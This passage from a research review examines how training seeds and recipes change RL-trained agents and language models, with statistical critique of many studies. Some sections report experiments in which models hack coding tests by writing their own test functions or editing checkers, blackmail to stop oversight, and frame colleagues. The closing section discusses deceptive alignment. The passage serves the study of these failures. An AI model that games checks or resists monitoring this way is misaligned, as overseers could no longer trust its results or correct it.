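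Wolski and colleagues point out that a few weak seeds can disproportionately affect cross-play averages. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. If every seed plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, so 38% of the runs affect 64% of the results. The pairings also aren't independent measurements, because each policy appears in seven of them. They therefore used each seed in only one pairing per version to estimate uncertainty. They also found that cross-play scores tend to fall into several clusters, which are lost in an average.

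### Differences that nobody designed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek chose a task with two obvious solutions, and Hanabi's interchangeable colors invite arbitrary conventions. Runs can also differ in tasks that nobody set up to be ambiguous. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with a network that gives each legal move a probability and a search that looks ahead from the more promising ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared runs of this recipe with different seeds. The table shows the probabilities that four trained networks gave to two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, before any search:

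| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defense) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues note that there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory. The average probability of the Berlin defense over the four runs is 49%, but no run is close to that because each settled almost entirely on one reply, as expected from the model with two equally rewarded actions. Four runs are too few to estimate how often training settles on each reply, since an even split among four is compatible with anywhere from 7% to 93% of runs settling on the Berlin defense.

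AlphaZero's preference between two good replies varied between runs, but other aspects of its learning varied much less. In a second run, human chess concepts such as threats became detectable at similar points in training and in similar layers of the network. Three runs also narrowed their choice of White's first move by a similar amount, from 20 roughly equally likely options to a spread equivalent to choosing evenly among seven or eight.

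Simulated robots also learn different ways of doing the same task. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten seeds on each of 18 control tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run. They measured how different the runs were by

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s), \pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\big],$$

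where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are policies from two runs, $s$ is a situation that the trained policies encounter and $D$ measures the difference between their action probabilities. Under two standard algorithms, the policies earned high returns but differed greatly by this measure.

The measure, a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can exaggerate differences in behavior. If two policies draw their actions from normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the divergence in either direction is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence, although the mean actions are no further apart. But the cheetahs also moved in visibly different ways. From the same starting position, one began with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

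These differences appeared under the training conditions, so they don't show how the runs would behave elsewhere. The measure can also miss off-distribution differences. For example, $\mathcal{V}$ would be zero for two maze policies, one that follows color and one that follows shape.

### Where runs agree

Seeds don't always produce different behavior. Besides the yellow-line maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They report that the misgeneralization in all their experiments was consistent across seeds. In CoinRun, moving right was probably much easier to learn than recognizing the coin, so a developer could forecast the failure without knowing the seed.

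Agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience often vary little too. Töpperwien and colleagues trained such agents to reach specified goals and describe the seed variance as small across all four environments. The average variance in success rate was between 0.0025 and 0.0043, or standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points. That is small compared with the differences between the settings they studied, but it could still matter when choosing between two similar policies. Some of this variation may be measurement noise.

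*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) gives similar evidence from physical robots. It reports training 28 additional agents with new seeds and testing each seed on 12 attempts. About 90% of the scores changed by less than 2%, and the largest change was 6%. However, the paper compares the original run with the average of all three runs, including the original, so the changes are a third smaller than they would be against the two new runs alone. For one agent that reached for a target, the original score was 0.935 and the new ones were 0.920 and 0.919. The paper lists a change of 1.07%, but the new runs averaged about 1.7% lower than the original.

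Training on fixed data may help explain this agreement. In ordinary RL, chance differences early in training change which experience the agent learns from, and this feedback amplifies them. Fixed data removes that feedback. But these experiments did not compare learning from fixed data with learning from the agent's own attempts on the same task, so the explanation remains untested.

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot tests its off-distribution behavior. *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022) reports that agents trained with different seeds performed differently on the real robot. The agent that did worst there had also failed to learn the best policy in simulation, so the difference was partly a training failure, which a developer could have noticed before using the robot.

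### What the game results leave open

The maze comes from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Many researchers use it to test agents on levels they haven't played, but their results rarely show how individual runs differ. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, gives means and standard deviations over three seeds for agents trained on 500 levels. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise, and it can't show whether the runs form separate groups.

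The choice of test levels can also change a conclusion. Procgen picks new levels each time unless the researcher fixes the seed that generates them. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports testing the same trained agents on three different draws of levels from one game. The difference between two network designs had a $p$-value of 0.028 on one draw and 0.27 on another. When researchers test agents from two training seeds on different draws, some of the apparent difference between the agents may come from the levels.

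The clearest evidence of seed-dependent goals therefore still comes from small networks in very simple worlds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn any meaningful general rule. Objects in pure red or green are rare in real images, so the ambiguity between color grids may be rare too. They expect agents trained on richer images to show a true preference between color and shape, but did not test this.

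Their maze also has no training level that distinguishes a yellow object from a line. In practice, a few training situations would probably reveal the difference between the intended goal and a substitute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that this may not be enough to rule out the substitute. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses no return on the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the maximum. Training can therefore still produce that policy if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

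The experiments used grid worlds modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of the training mazes was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the dish instead.

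Abdel Sadek and colleagues report these results as averages over seeds, so a middling score near the threshold could mean that some runs scored high and others low. They also mapped which cheese positions an agent could handle, but only for the first of eight seeds in each condition. Mapping every seed would show whether the agents fail at the same positions.

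## Differences between runs in RL-trained language models

A chatbot trained with RL depends on more chance events than a maze agent does, because its pretrained weights and the reward model that scores its answers each come from a single training run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated both stages of reward-model training with new seeds and traced how the differences affected the policies.

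### From reward model to policy

They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model's seed determined its initial weights and which part of the pretraining text it saw. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preferences between pairs of answers.

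Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Training fits the scores to the probability that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1))}}.$$

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers people prefer depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this harmless ambiguity with a small penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero. The preference data still don't determine how a reward model scores answers unlike those in the data.

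On held-out pairs of summaries, the 25 largest reward models agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The simplest way to use such a model is best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how other reward models scored the summary that a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked from 64.

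| Scored by | One random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that picked | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretrained checkpoint | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others with a different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About 11% of the gain disappeared with a new fine-tuning seed and 24% with a new pretraining seed. At the smallest size the losses were 6% and 20%, so using larger reward models did not reduce these losses. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a checkpoint and 40% if they didn't.

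RL moves the policy further from the preference data than best-of-$n$ does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with PPO to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where the second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries per prompt and checked whether the reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement fell during training. It fell most when $\lambda$ was small, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

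D'Amour and colleagues had to choose the shift that exposed one predictor's mistakes in their random-feature model. RL against a reward model produces such shifts automatically, because the policy gets more reward for answers that its own reward model overrates.

If every policy run uses the same saved reward model, all the runs share its errors, and new policy seeds won't show how another reward model would have changed the result. The pretraining seed also matters, even without RL. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating safety training from one checkpoint hardly changes which prompts get past a model's refusals, while repeating pretraining on the same data changes this noticeably.

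### What an ensemble can average out

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. Suppose each score is the true quality of the answer plus three independent errors: one that all the reward models share, one from the pretraining seed and one from the fine-tuning seed. Call their variances $\sigma_b^2$, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$. The error variance of an average over five models is then

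$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{5} \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_f^2}{5},$$

depending on whether the five share a checkpoint or each have their own. If all three variances are 1, a single model has an error variance of 3, and the two ensembles have 2.2 and 1.4. Adding more members can never bring it below 1, the variance of the shared error.

Eisenstein and colleagues found roughly this order. They used best-of-64 with the largest reward models, and a still larger reward model judged the summaries. The chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with five pretraining seeds. The next table gives the judge's average scores for summaries from policies trained with RL under the weakest penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$.

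| Size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At the largest model size, varying the pretraining seed added almost nothing beyond varying the fine-tuning seed. At the smallest, even the better ensemble did not prevent reward hacking. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 increased the reward the policy got from that ensemble but lowered the judge's score for the policy from −0.37 to −0.82. The judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may also have missed some errors. A separate language model that had not seen those data found more reward hacking.

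Some of the remaining errors are easy to see. In the preference data for the assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RL, the policies trained against three of the five individual reward models gave lists about half the time, as did the policy trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble and copied longer passages from the post. On the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

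Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores from their average, but this can't correct an error that all members share. They suggest that disagreement between members is useful on answers close to the preference data, but that the members can all be wrong in the same direction on answers far from it. Shared errors are at least easier to forecast than errors that differ between reward models. A developer who sees summaries grow longer under every reward model can expect the same from the next one, but has less idea whether the next policy will write lists.

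### Stable scores on benchmarks

Repeated RL runs now often get very similar scores on the tasks their developers care about. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems and repeated some of the runs with three seeds. The standard deviation in the share of problems solved was 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for those with 7 billion.

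They also varied the reward. One version ran each program only on tests with short inputs, so a slow program could pass, and another ran it on every test. The table compares the two at 32 billion parameters, with standard deviations over the three seeds. The failure rates are for hard problems only.

| Tests used for the reward | Problems solved | Too slow or too much memory | Wrong answer or crash |
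|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs only | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 37.5% ± 0.7 |
| All | 61.6% ± 0.2 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The types of failure were stable enough across seeds that a developer could forecast them from the reward. The two rewards led to almost the same share of solved problems, but one produced twice as many programs that ran out of time or memory. Someone who looked only at the share solved would have missed this difference. It came from the choice of reward, but a difference between seeds could be hidden in the same way.

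In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions with a search engine. Over five seeds, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 42.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The largest standard deviation on a single benchmark was 2.6 points, but that benchmark had 125 questions, and chance alone could produce up to 4.4 points. On another benchmark, with 12,576 questions, the standard deviation was 1.5 points and chance alone could produce at most 0.44, so the runs did differ there. Ma and colleagues call five seeds a modest sample.

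An average over benchmarks can also hide changes in the individual scores. Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, trained a model on geometry problems with pictures and tested it on five other benchmarks. Two seeds of the standard recipe differed by about 0.2 points in their average score. When they compared two training methods on a smaller model, both averaged 45.0%, but one benchmark had risen by 2.5 points and another had fallen by 2.1.

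A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, an estimate of 0.5 points is compatible with a true value of about 3. One behavior can also vary widely between runs while others don't. In all three of the paper's runs, the model reasoned in Greek and at about the same length, but the share of answers without the final line that the scoring program looks for ranged from 3% to 41%.

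Benchmark scores are similar across runs partly because a run that solves fewer problems can still gain reward, so further training tends to bring it closer to the others. Training doesn't correct differences this way in behavior that doesn't affect the reward, such as what the model does when it finds compromising information about a colleague.

### Repeated runs tested on other behavior

A few experiments in 2026 repeated RL training and then examined this kind of behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into its code, and a prompt described both hacks. They did five runs this way and four more starting from a model first trained on roughly 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking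 as acceptable.

By the end of training, the models that learned to hack were hacking in nearly 100% of attempts. Jose and Stastny then gave them unrelated tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from introducing a system that monitors the model. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a made-up compliance violation. A combined misalignment score ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 over the five runs with the prompt alone, and from 0.37 to 0.55 over the four runs with the documents. Some of the variation within each group must be measurement noise, since the blackmail and framing tests had only 100 samples per run.

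The documents were meant to stop reward hacking from spreading into broader misalignment, but every run that used them scored worse than every run that didn't. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so this result has a probability of 1/126, or 0.008, if the documents make no difference. The test treats each run, rather than each answer, as one observation, so it accounts for seed variance. From these results, a developer can predict that the documents will worsen misalignment, but not how misaligned a particular run will be.

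Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used a similar setup at the UK AI Security Institute, with two seeds per model. The models first learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. Without further hints, both seeds of Olmo-7B and both seeds of Olmo-32B learned to hack, while both seeds of two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, did not. The seed therefore didn't change whether a model learned to hack, but the resulting policies behaved differently when they could frame a colleague:

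| Model and setup | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, documents only | 65% | 39% |
| Olmo-7B, documents and hints in the prompt | 44% | 71% |
| Olmo-32B, documents only | 25% | 15% |

The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 attempts each. If so, the two Olmo-7B gaps are about four standard errors, too large to be measurement noise, while the Olmo-32B gap is only 1.8 standard errors. Golechha and colleagues chose by hand which checkpoint to test, soon after hacking had peaked, so part of each gap may reflect when they stopped the run. Two seeds are too few to tell whether 39% or 65% is closer to typical.

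Other results come from one run per condition. Golechha and colleagues noticed that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy coincided with reasoning that didn't mention the hack. They declined to call the penalty the cause because they had not repeated the experiment with more seeds.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hacks learned in an arithmetic game, where models can edit the program that checks their answer, carry over to ordinary programming problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After fine-tuning on data that contained about 1% cheating, followed by RL, it cheated in 41%. The rate also rose in two other models, so the increase is probably not an accident of one run. But Khalifa and colleagues report only one rate for each model, with no spread over seeds.

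The differences between Khalifa and colleagues' models are harder to interpret. When they used RL without the fine-tuning step, two of eight models learned to hack. One run without hacking is compatible with up to 95% of that model's runs hacking, so a different set of models could have hacked with another seed. The models that hacked also did so in different ways, with one rewriting the checking program and another changing the target number. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this difference to the cheating examples that only the first model had seen. That is plausible, but a chance success early in RL could also have made one hack dominate, as in the three-action model.

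There is more evidence on when reward hacking begins, with 325 runs in *SimHack*, but when a policy starts hacking during training doesn't show what it will do outside the training distribution.

### Why researchers rarely repeat the largest runs

One of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,300 GPU-hours. Fifty-nine clean runs, the number needed to bound the share of bad runs at 5%, would take about 665,000 GPU-hours. Zheng and colleagues repeated runs for only three of their six rewards, and only in the setting where the model reasons without tools. A company training a model to sell has even less reason to repeat a run. The second run costs as much as the first and will probably score about the same, so spending the money on a better training recipe would improve the product more.

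Researchers can repeat training on large models when the training is short. Jose and Stastny's runs on a 70-billion-parameter model each lasted only 24 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds on models with up to 671 billion parameters, but they used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require the model to generate its own training data.

Repeating only the last stage of training also misses random variation from earlier stages. Zheng and colleagues prepared a model to use programming tools through two rounds of RL and two of supervised fine-tuning, each done once. They then trained it with the six rewards, starting all six runs from the same checkpoint. The pretraining seed had a large effect on Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, but the largest of these had 3 billion parameters, and repeating pretraining costs far more for a model many times that size.

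Results from smaller models don't settle what to expect from larger ones. Zheng and colleagues found less variation in benchmark scores at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models did not shrink with size.

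## Forecasting behavior from the recipe

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large run dozens of times, so they would like to predict what a recipe will do from one run or none. Typical scores are the easiest to forecast, at least for image classifiers.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models on ordinary and shifted test images. The models ranged from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks and differed in architecture, training algorithm, amount of data, length of training and seed. For many shifts, a model's accuracy on the ordinary images predicted its accuracy on the shifted ones almost perfectly.

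The relationship is close to a straight line after a rescaling. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Its inverse, the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a gain from 97% to 98% counts for more than a gain from 60% to 61%. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b.$$

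| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| Wildlife photographs, without pretraining | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel noise | 0.44 |

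On shifts where plotting shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy gave a clear line, training for longer, adding data or changing the hyperparameters moved a model along the line but not off it. A developer with a new recipe can therefore predict the model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy, if someone has already tested other models on the same shift.

A simplified model shows why a line can appear. Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class form a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, centered on $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers according to the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, which gives it an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, add a vector $\beta\Delta$ in a random direction (with $\|\Delta\| = 1$), and multiply $\sigma$ by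 $\gamma$. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The last term moves individual classifiers off the line. When the number of dimensions is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the term has a typical size of only $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt{d})$. With the values Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, a classifier with 95% accuracy before the shift should get about 87.5% after it, give or take one point.

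The argument fails if the shift is not random with respect to the classifier. If $\Delta$ points directly against one classifier's weights, the last term becomes large and that classifier's accuracy drops sharply, much as in the random-feature model of D'Amour and colleagues.

The linear relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data also fails under some ordinary shifts. In one task, models detected tumors in images of tissue and were tested on images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so the seed can't be its only cause.

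The pixel noise in the table is equally strong in every direction, whereas real images vary much more in some directions than in others. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The theory doesn't predict which real shifts will produce a line, so a developer has to check each one with existing models.

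### Why the line doesn't separate runs of one recipe

Jordan found that runs of one recipe show little correlation between their accuracies on different image collections. This can be true even if the line holds, because these runs have almost the same ordinary accuracy, so it can predict very little about their differences on other collections.

With measurement noise removed, Jordan's ImageNet runs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary images and about 0.18 points on each of two shifted collections. If one point of ordinary accuracy is worth about one point of shifted accuracy, the line explains only $(0.034/0.18)^2$, or about 4%, of the variance between runs. Now take a varied collection of models whose ordinary accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, and scatter them around the same line by the same 0.18 points. The line then explains

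$$R^2 = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 0.18^2} = 0.9997.$$

The $R^2$ across models can therefore be high even when seeds make a substantial difference. On pixelated images, D'Amour and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. In the same varied collection, that much scatter would still give an $R^2$ of about 0.95.

Miller and colleagues discuss the underspecification results and see no clear contradiction with their own. The speech recognizer's best run on audiobooks was its worst on volunteers' recordings, but this is not evidence against the linear trend they found, because its six runs were only 0.04 points apart on audiobooks.

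The line also predicts only how many answers are right. It can't predict which object a maze agent will choose if the agent reaches an object quickly in every test. That requires forecasting the behavior itself and how it varies between training runs.

### Forecasting when reward hacking begins

*SimHack* makes such a forecast for $t_{50}$, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Deng and colleagues used 325 RL runs over 33 recipes, in which Qwen3 language models learned to solve LeetCode programming problems. In the main environment, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can pass by writing its own easy version of the function.

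A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own. Honest solutions and successful hacks therefore earn the same reward, like the two successful actions in Geodesic's model. Deng and colleagues found a case where a policy that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach $t_{50}$ than one that hacked less. They also found that the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate changed the onset even with the same starting policy.

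The simulator ignores the network's weights. For each problem $i$, it keeps track of the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. It stores them as logits, with the logit of "something else" fixed at 0:

$$S_{i,t} = \text{softmax}\big(Z_{i,0} + \Delta_{i,t},\ 0\big).$$

$Z_{i,0}$ holds the two starting logits, which Deng and colleagues estimated by sampling answers from the starting policy, and $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the change due to training. Each simulated step then works as follows:

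1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw each rollout's outcome from $S_{i,t}$.
2. Compare each rollout's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, to get its advantage.
3. Use the advantages to calculate $A_t$ and $b_t$, and update every problem:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both let the outcome on one problem change the probabilities on others, so a hack found on one can spread. Deng and colleagues fitted the strength of these connections to a few real runs. Their full version also smooths the updates over time.

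A steady change in a logit can look like a sudden change in behavior. Suppose a model's answers to one problem are 10% correct, 1% hacks and 89% something else. Raising the hacking logit by 2 increases the share of hacks to 7%. Raising it by 2 again increases the share to 36%, and a third increase of 2 brings it to 80%.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, with 100 simulations of each. They had also trained ten real seeds per recipe. They repeatedly split these into two groups of five, graded the simulator against one group, and treated the other as a forecast too, for comparison.

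| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator can forecast better than five real runs because the median of five runs is noisy. The five runs used for grading are just as noisy, so even a perfect forecast of the true median would appear wrong by roughly 17% (23.5% divided by $\sqrt{2}$, if the noise follows a bell curve). SimHack's error was lower than that, perhaps partly by luck, so ten runs per recipe are too few to tell how much error the simulator adds.

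One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, makes both methods look better than they are. Both forecast its onset with zero error, but Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches 50% hacking, and probably few or none of this recipe's runs reached that level. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The advantage is much less clear for the 20th percentile, which matters most to someone who will do only one run. The loss for this forecast penalizes a prediction that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. With the same recipe excluded, SimHack did better than five real runs on four recipes and worse on three.

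Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among problem orders they had designed by hand. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four orders they chose than with four that were more standard, such as easiest first. This is stronger evidence than a match with existing runs, because the simulator helped pick the orders before anyone trained on them.

Fitting the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours of training, while a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Deng and colleagues also sampled about a million answers from the larger model to estimate its starting probabilities, but had to do this only once for all eight recipes.

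Even a perfect forecast of the distribution of steps at which runs start hacking would leave much uncertainty about the next run. The 23.5% disagreement between groups of five runs implies that the starting step for single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the median. If the forecast median is step 100, about a third of runs would start hacking before step 60 or after step 140.

The results in the table all concern one loophole, one family of models and one pool of programming problems, and they cover behavior during training, where a detector can recognize the hack. SimHack doesn't forecast what a policy will do elsewhere. The policies from Jose and Stastny's runs differed in how often they blackmailed or framed someone, even though nearly all of their training rollouts had ended up as hacks.

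### Predicting which questions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict a model's behavior after fine-tuning from its internal computations beforehand. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, and other language models graded the harmlessness of their answers from 0 to 100. For each test question, they recorded the starting model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the question. They measured these activations along 150 random directions and used a linear regression on the measurements to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score on that question.

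The regression explained 22% to 52% of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fit. For example, after fine-tuning on financial advice, guessing the average score for every ordinary user question gave a typical error of 26.5 points. Predicting scores from the starting model's activations reduced this to 19.7.

The regression uses activations from before fine-tuning, but fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions. It then predicts the model's scores on other questions, so a developer who has already trained a model could use it to decide where to look for bad answers. To forecast the behavior of a model that hasn't been trained yet, the developer would have to fit the regression to one run and apply it to another. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this, so their result is about which questions a model answers badly rather than which training runs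 go wrong.

A model's behavior can differ greatly between questions. After fine-tuning on insecure code, one model averaged 74 for harmlessness on one version of a question about making money quickly and almost 100 on one about being bored. If those differences persist from run to run, a developer can forecast where a new run will fail without knowing its seed.

### Failures that runs share

There is good evidence that runs often fail in the same places. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models failed on passive sentences, and the CoinRun agents generally ran past the coin whatever their seed. Zhang and colleagues' runs, which used different learning-rate schedules, were also much alike. On 320 questions designed to elicit harmful answers, the largest lead in harmlessness of any run over one with a higher training loss was 2.1 points. With just 24 of these questions it was 15.7, so most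 of the apparent difference came from having too few questions.

Repeating training many more times lets researchers estimate how often trained networks get each input wrong. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a small network up to a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps using random batches of data. On a test set of 100 images, the chance of a mistake varied greatly between images, and mistakes on different images were nearly independent.

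An average run got 1.88 of the 100 images wrong. If every image were equally difficult, only about one pair of runs in 28 would share a mistake. If instead five images accounted for all the mistakes, each misclassified in 38% of runs, two runs would share about 0.7 mistakes on average. A developer could then name the five difficult images in advance but could not predict which of them the next run would get wrong.

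The experiment shows that runs can share weak points and still make different mistakes. Because these images came from the training distribution, it doesn't show whether errors are equally concentrated outside that distribution.

### The dispute over path dependence

Researchers disagree about whether such regularities mean that training reliably finds a particular kind of solution. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) use the term path dependence for how strongly a finished model's behavior depends on the course its training took. At the high extreme, chance events early in training determine which internal mechanisms a network forms, and later training builds on them. At the low extreme, the data and the architecture determine the result, and training replaces whatever doesn't fit.

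The two extremes make different predictions:

| Situation | Low path dependence | High path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, new seed | Nearly the same behavior, even off-distribution | Possibly different behavior |
| Another developer's slightly different code | Nearly the same behavior | Possibly different behavior |
| A test halfway through training | May no longer hold at the end | Usually still holds at the end |
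| A change made early in training | Usually disappears | Often lasts |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect these properties go together but say they have no proof. A commenter on their post argued that this probably varies between training processes, and they agreed.

Path dependence matters to alignment researchers because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so it can later pursue some other goal. In training, such a model is indistinguishable from one that shares its developer's aims, so which one a developer gets depends on what training favors among solutions that score equally well. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both high and low path dependence quite plausible.

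His evidence for high path dependence included the BERT models, and also RL recipes that learn a task with some seeds and fail with others. The BERT models are the better example, since a failed RL run is already easy to spot from its low training score.

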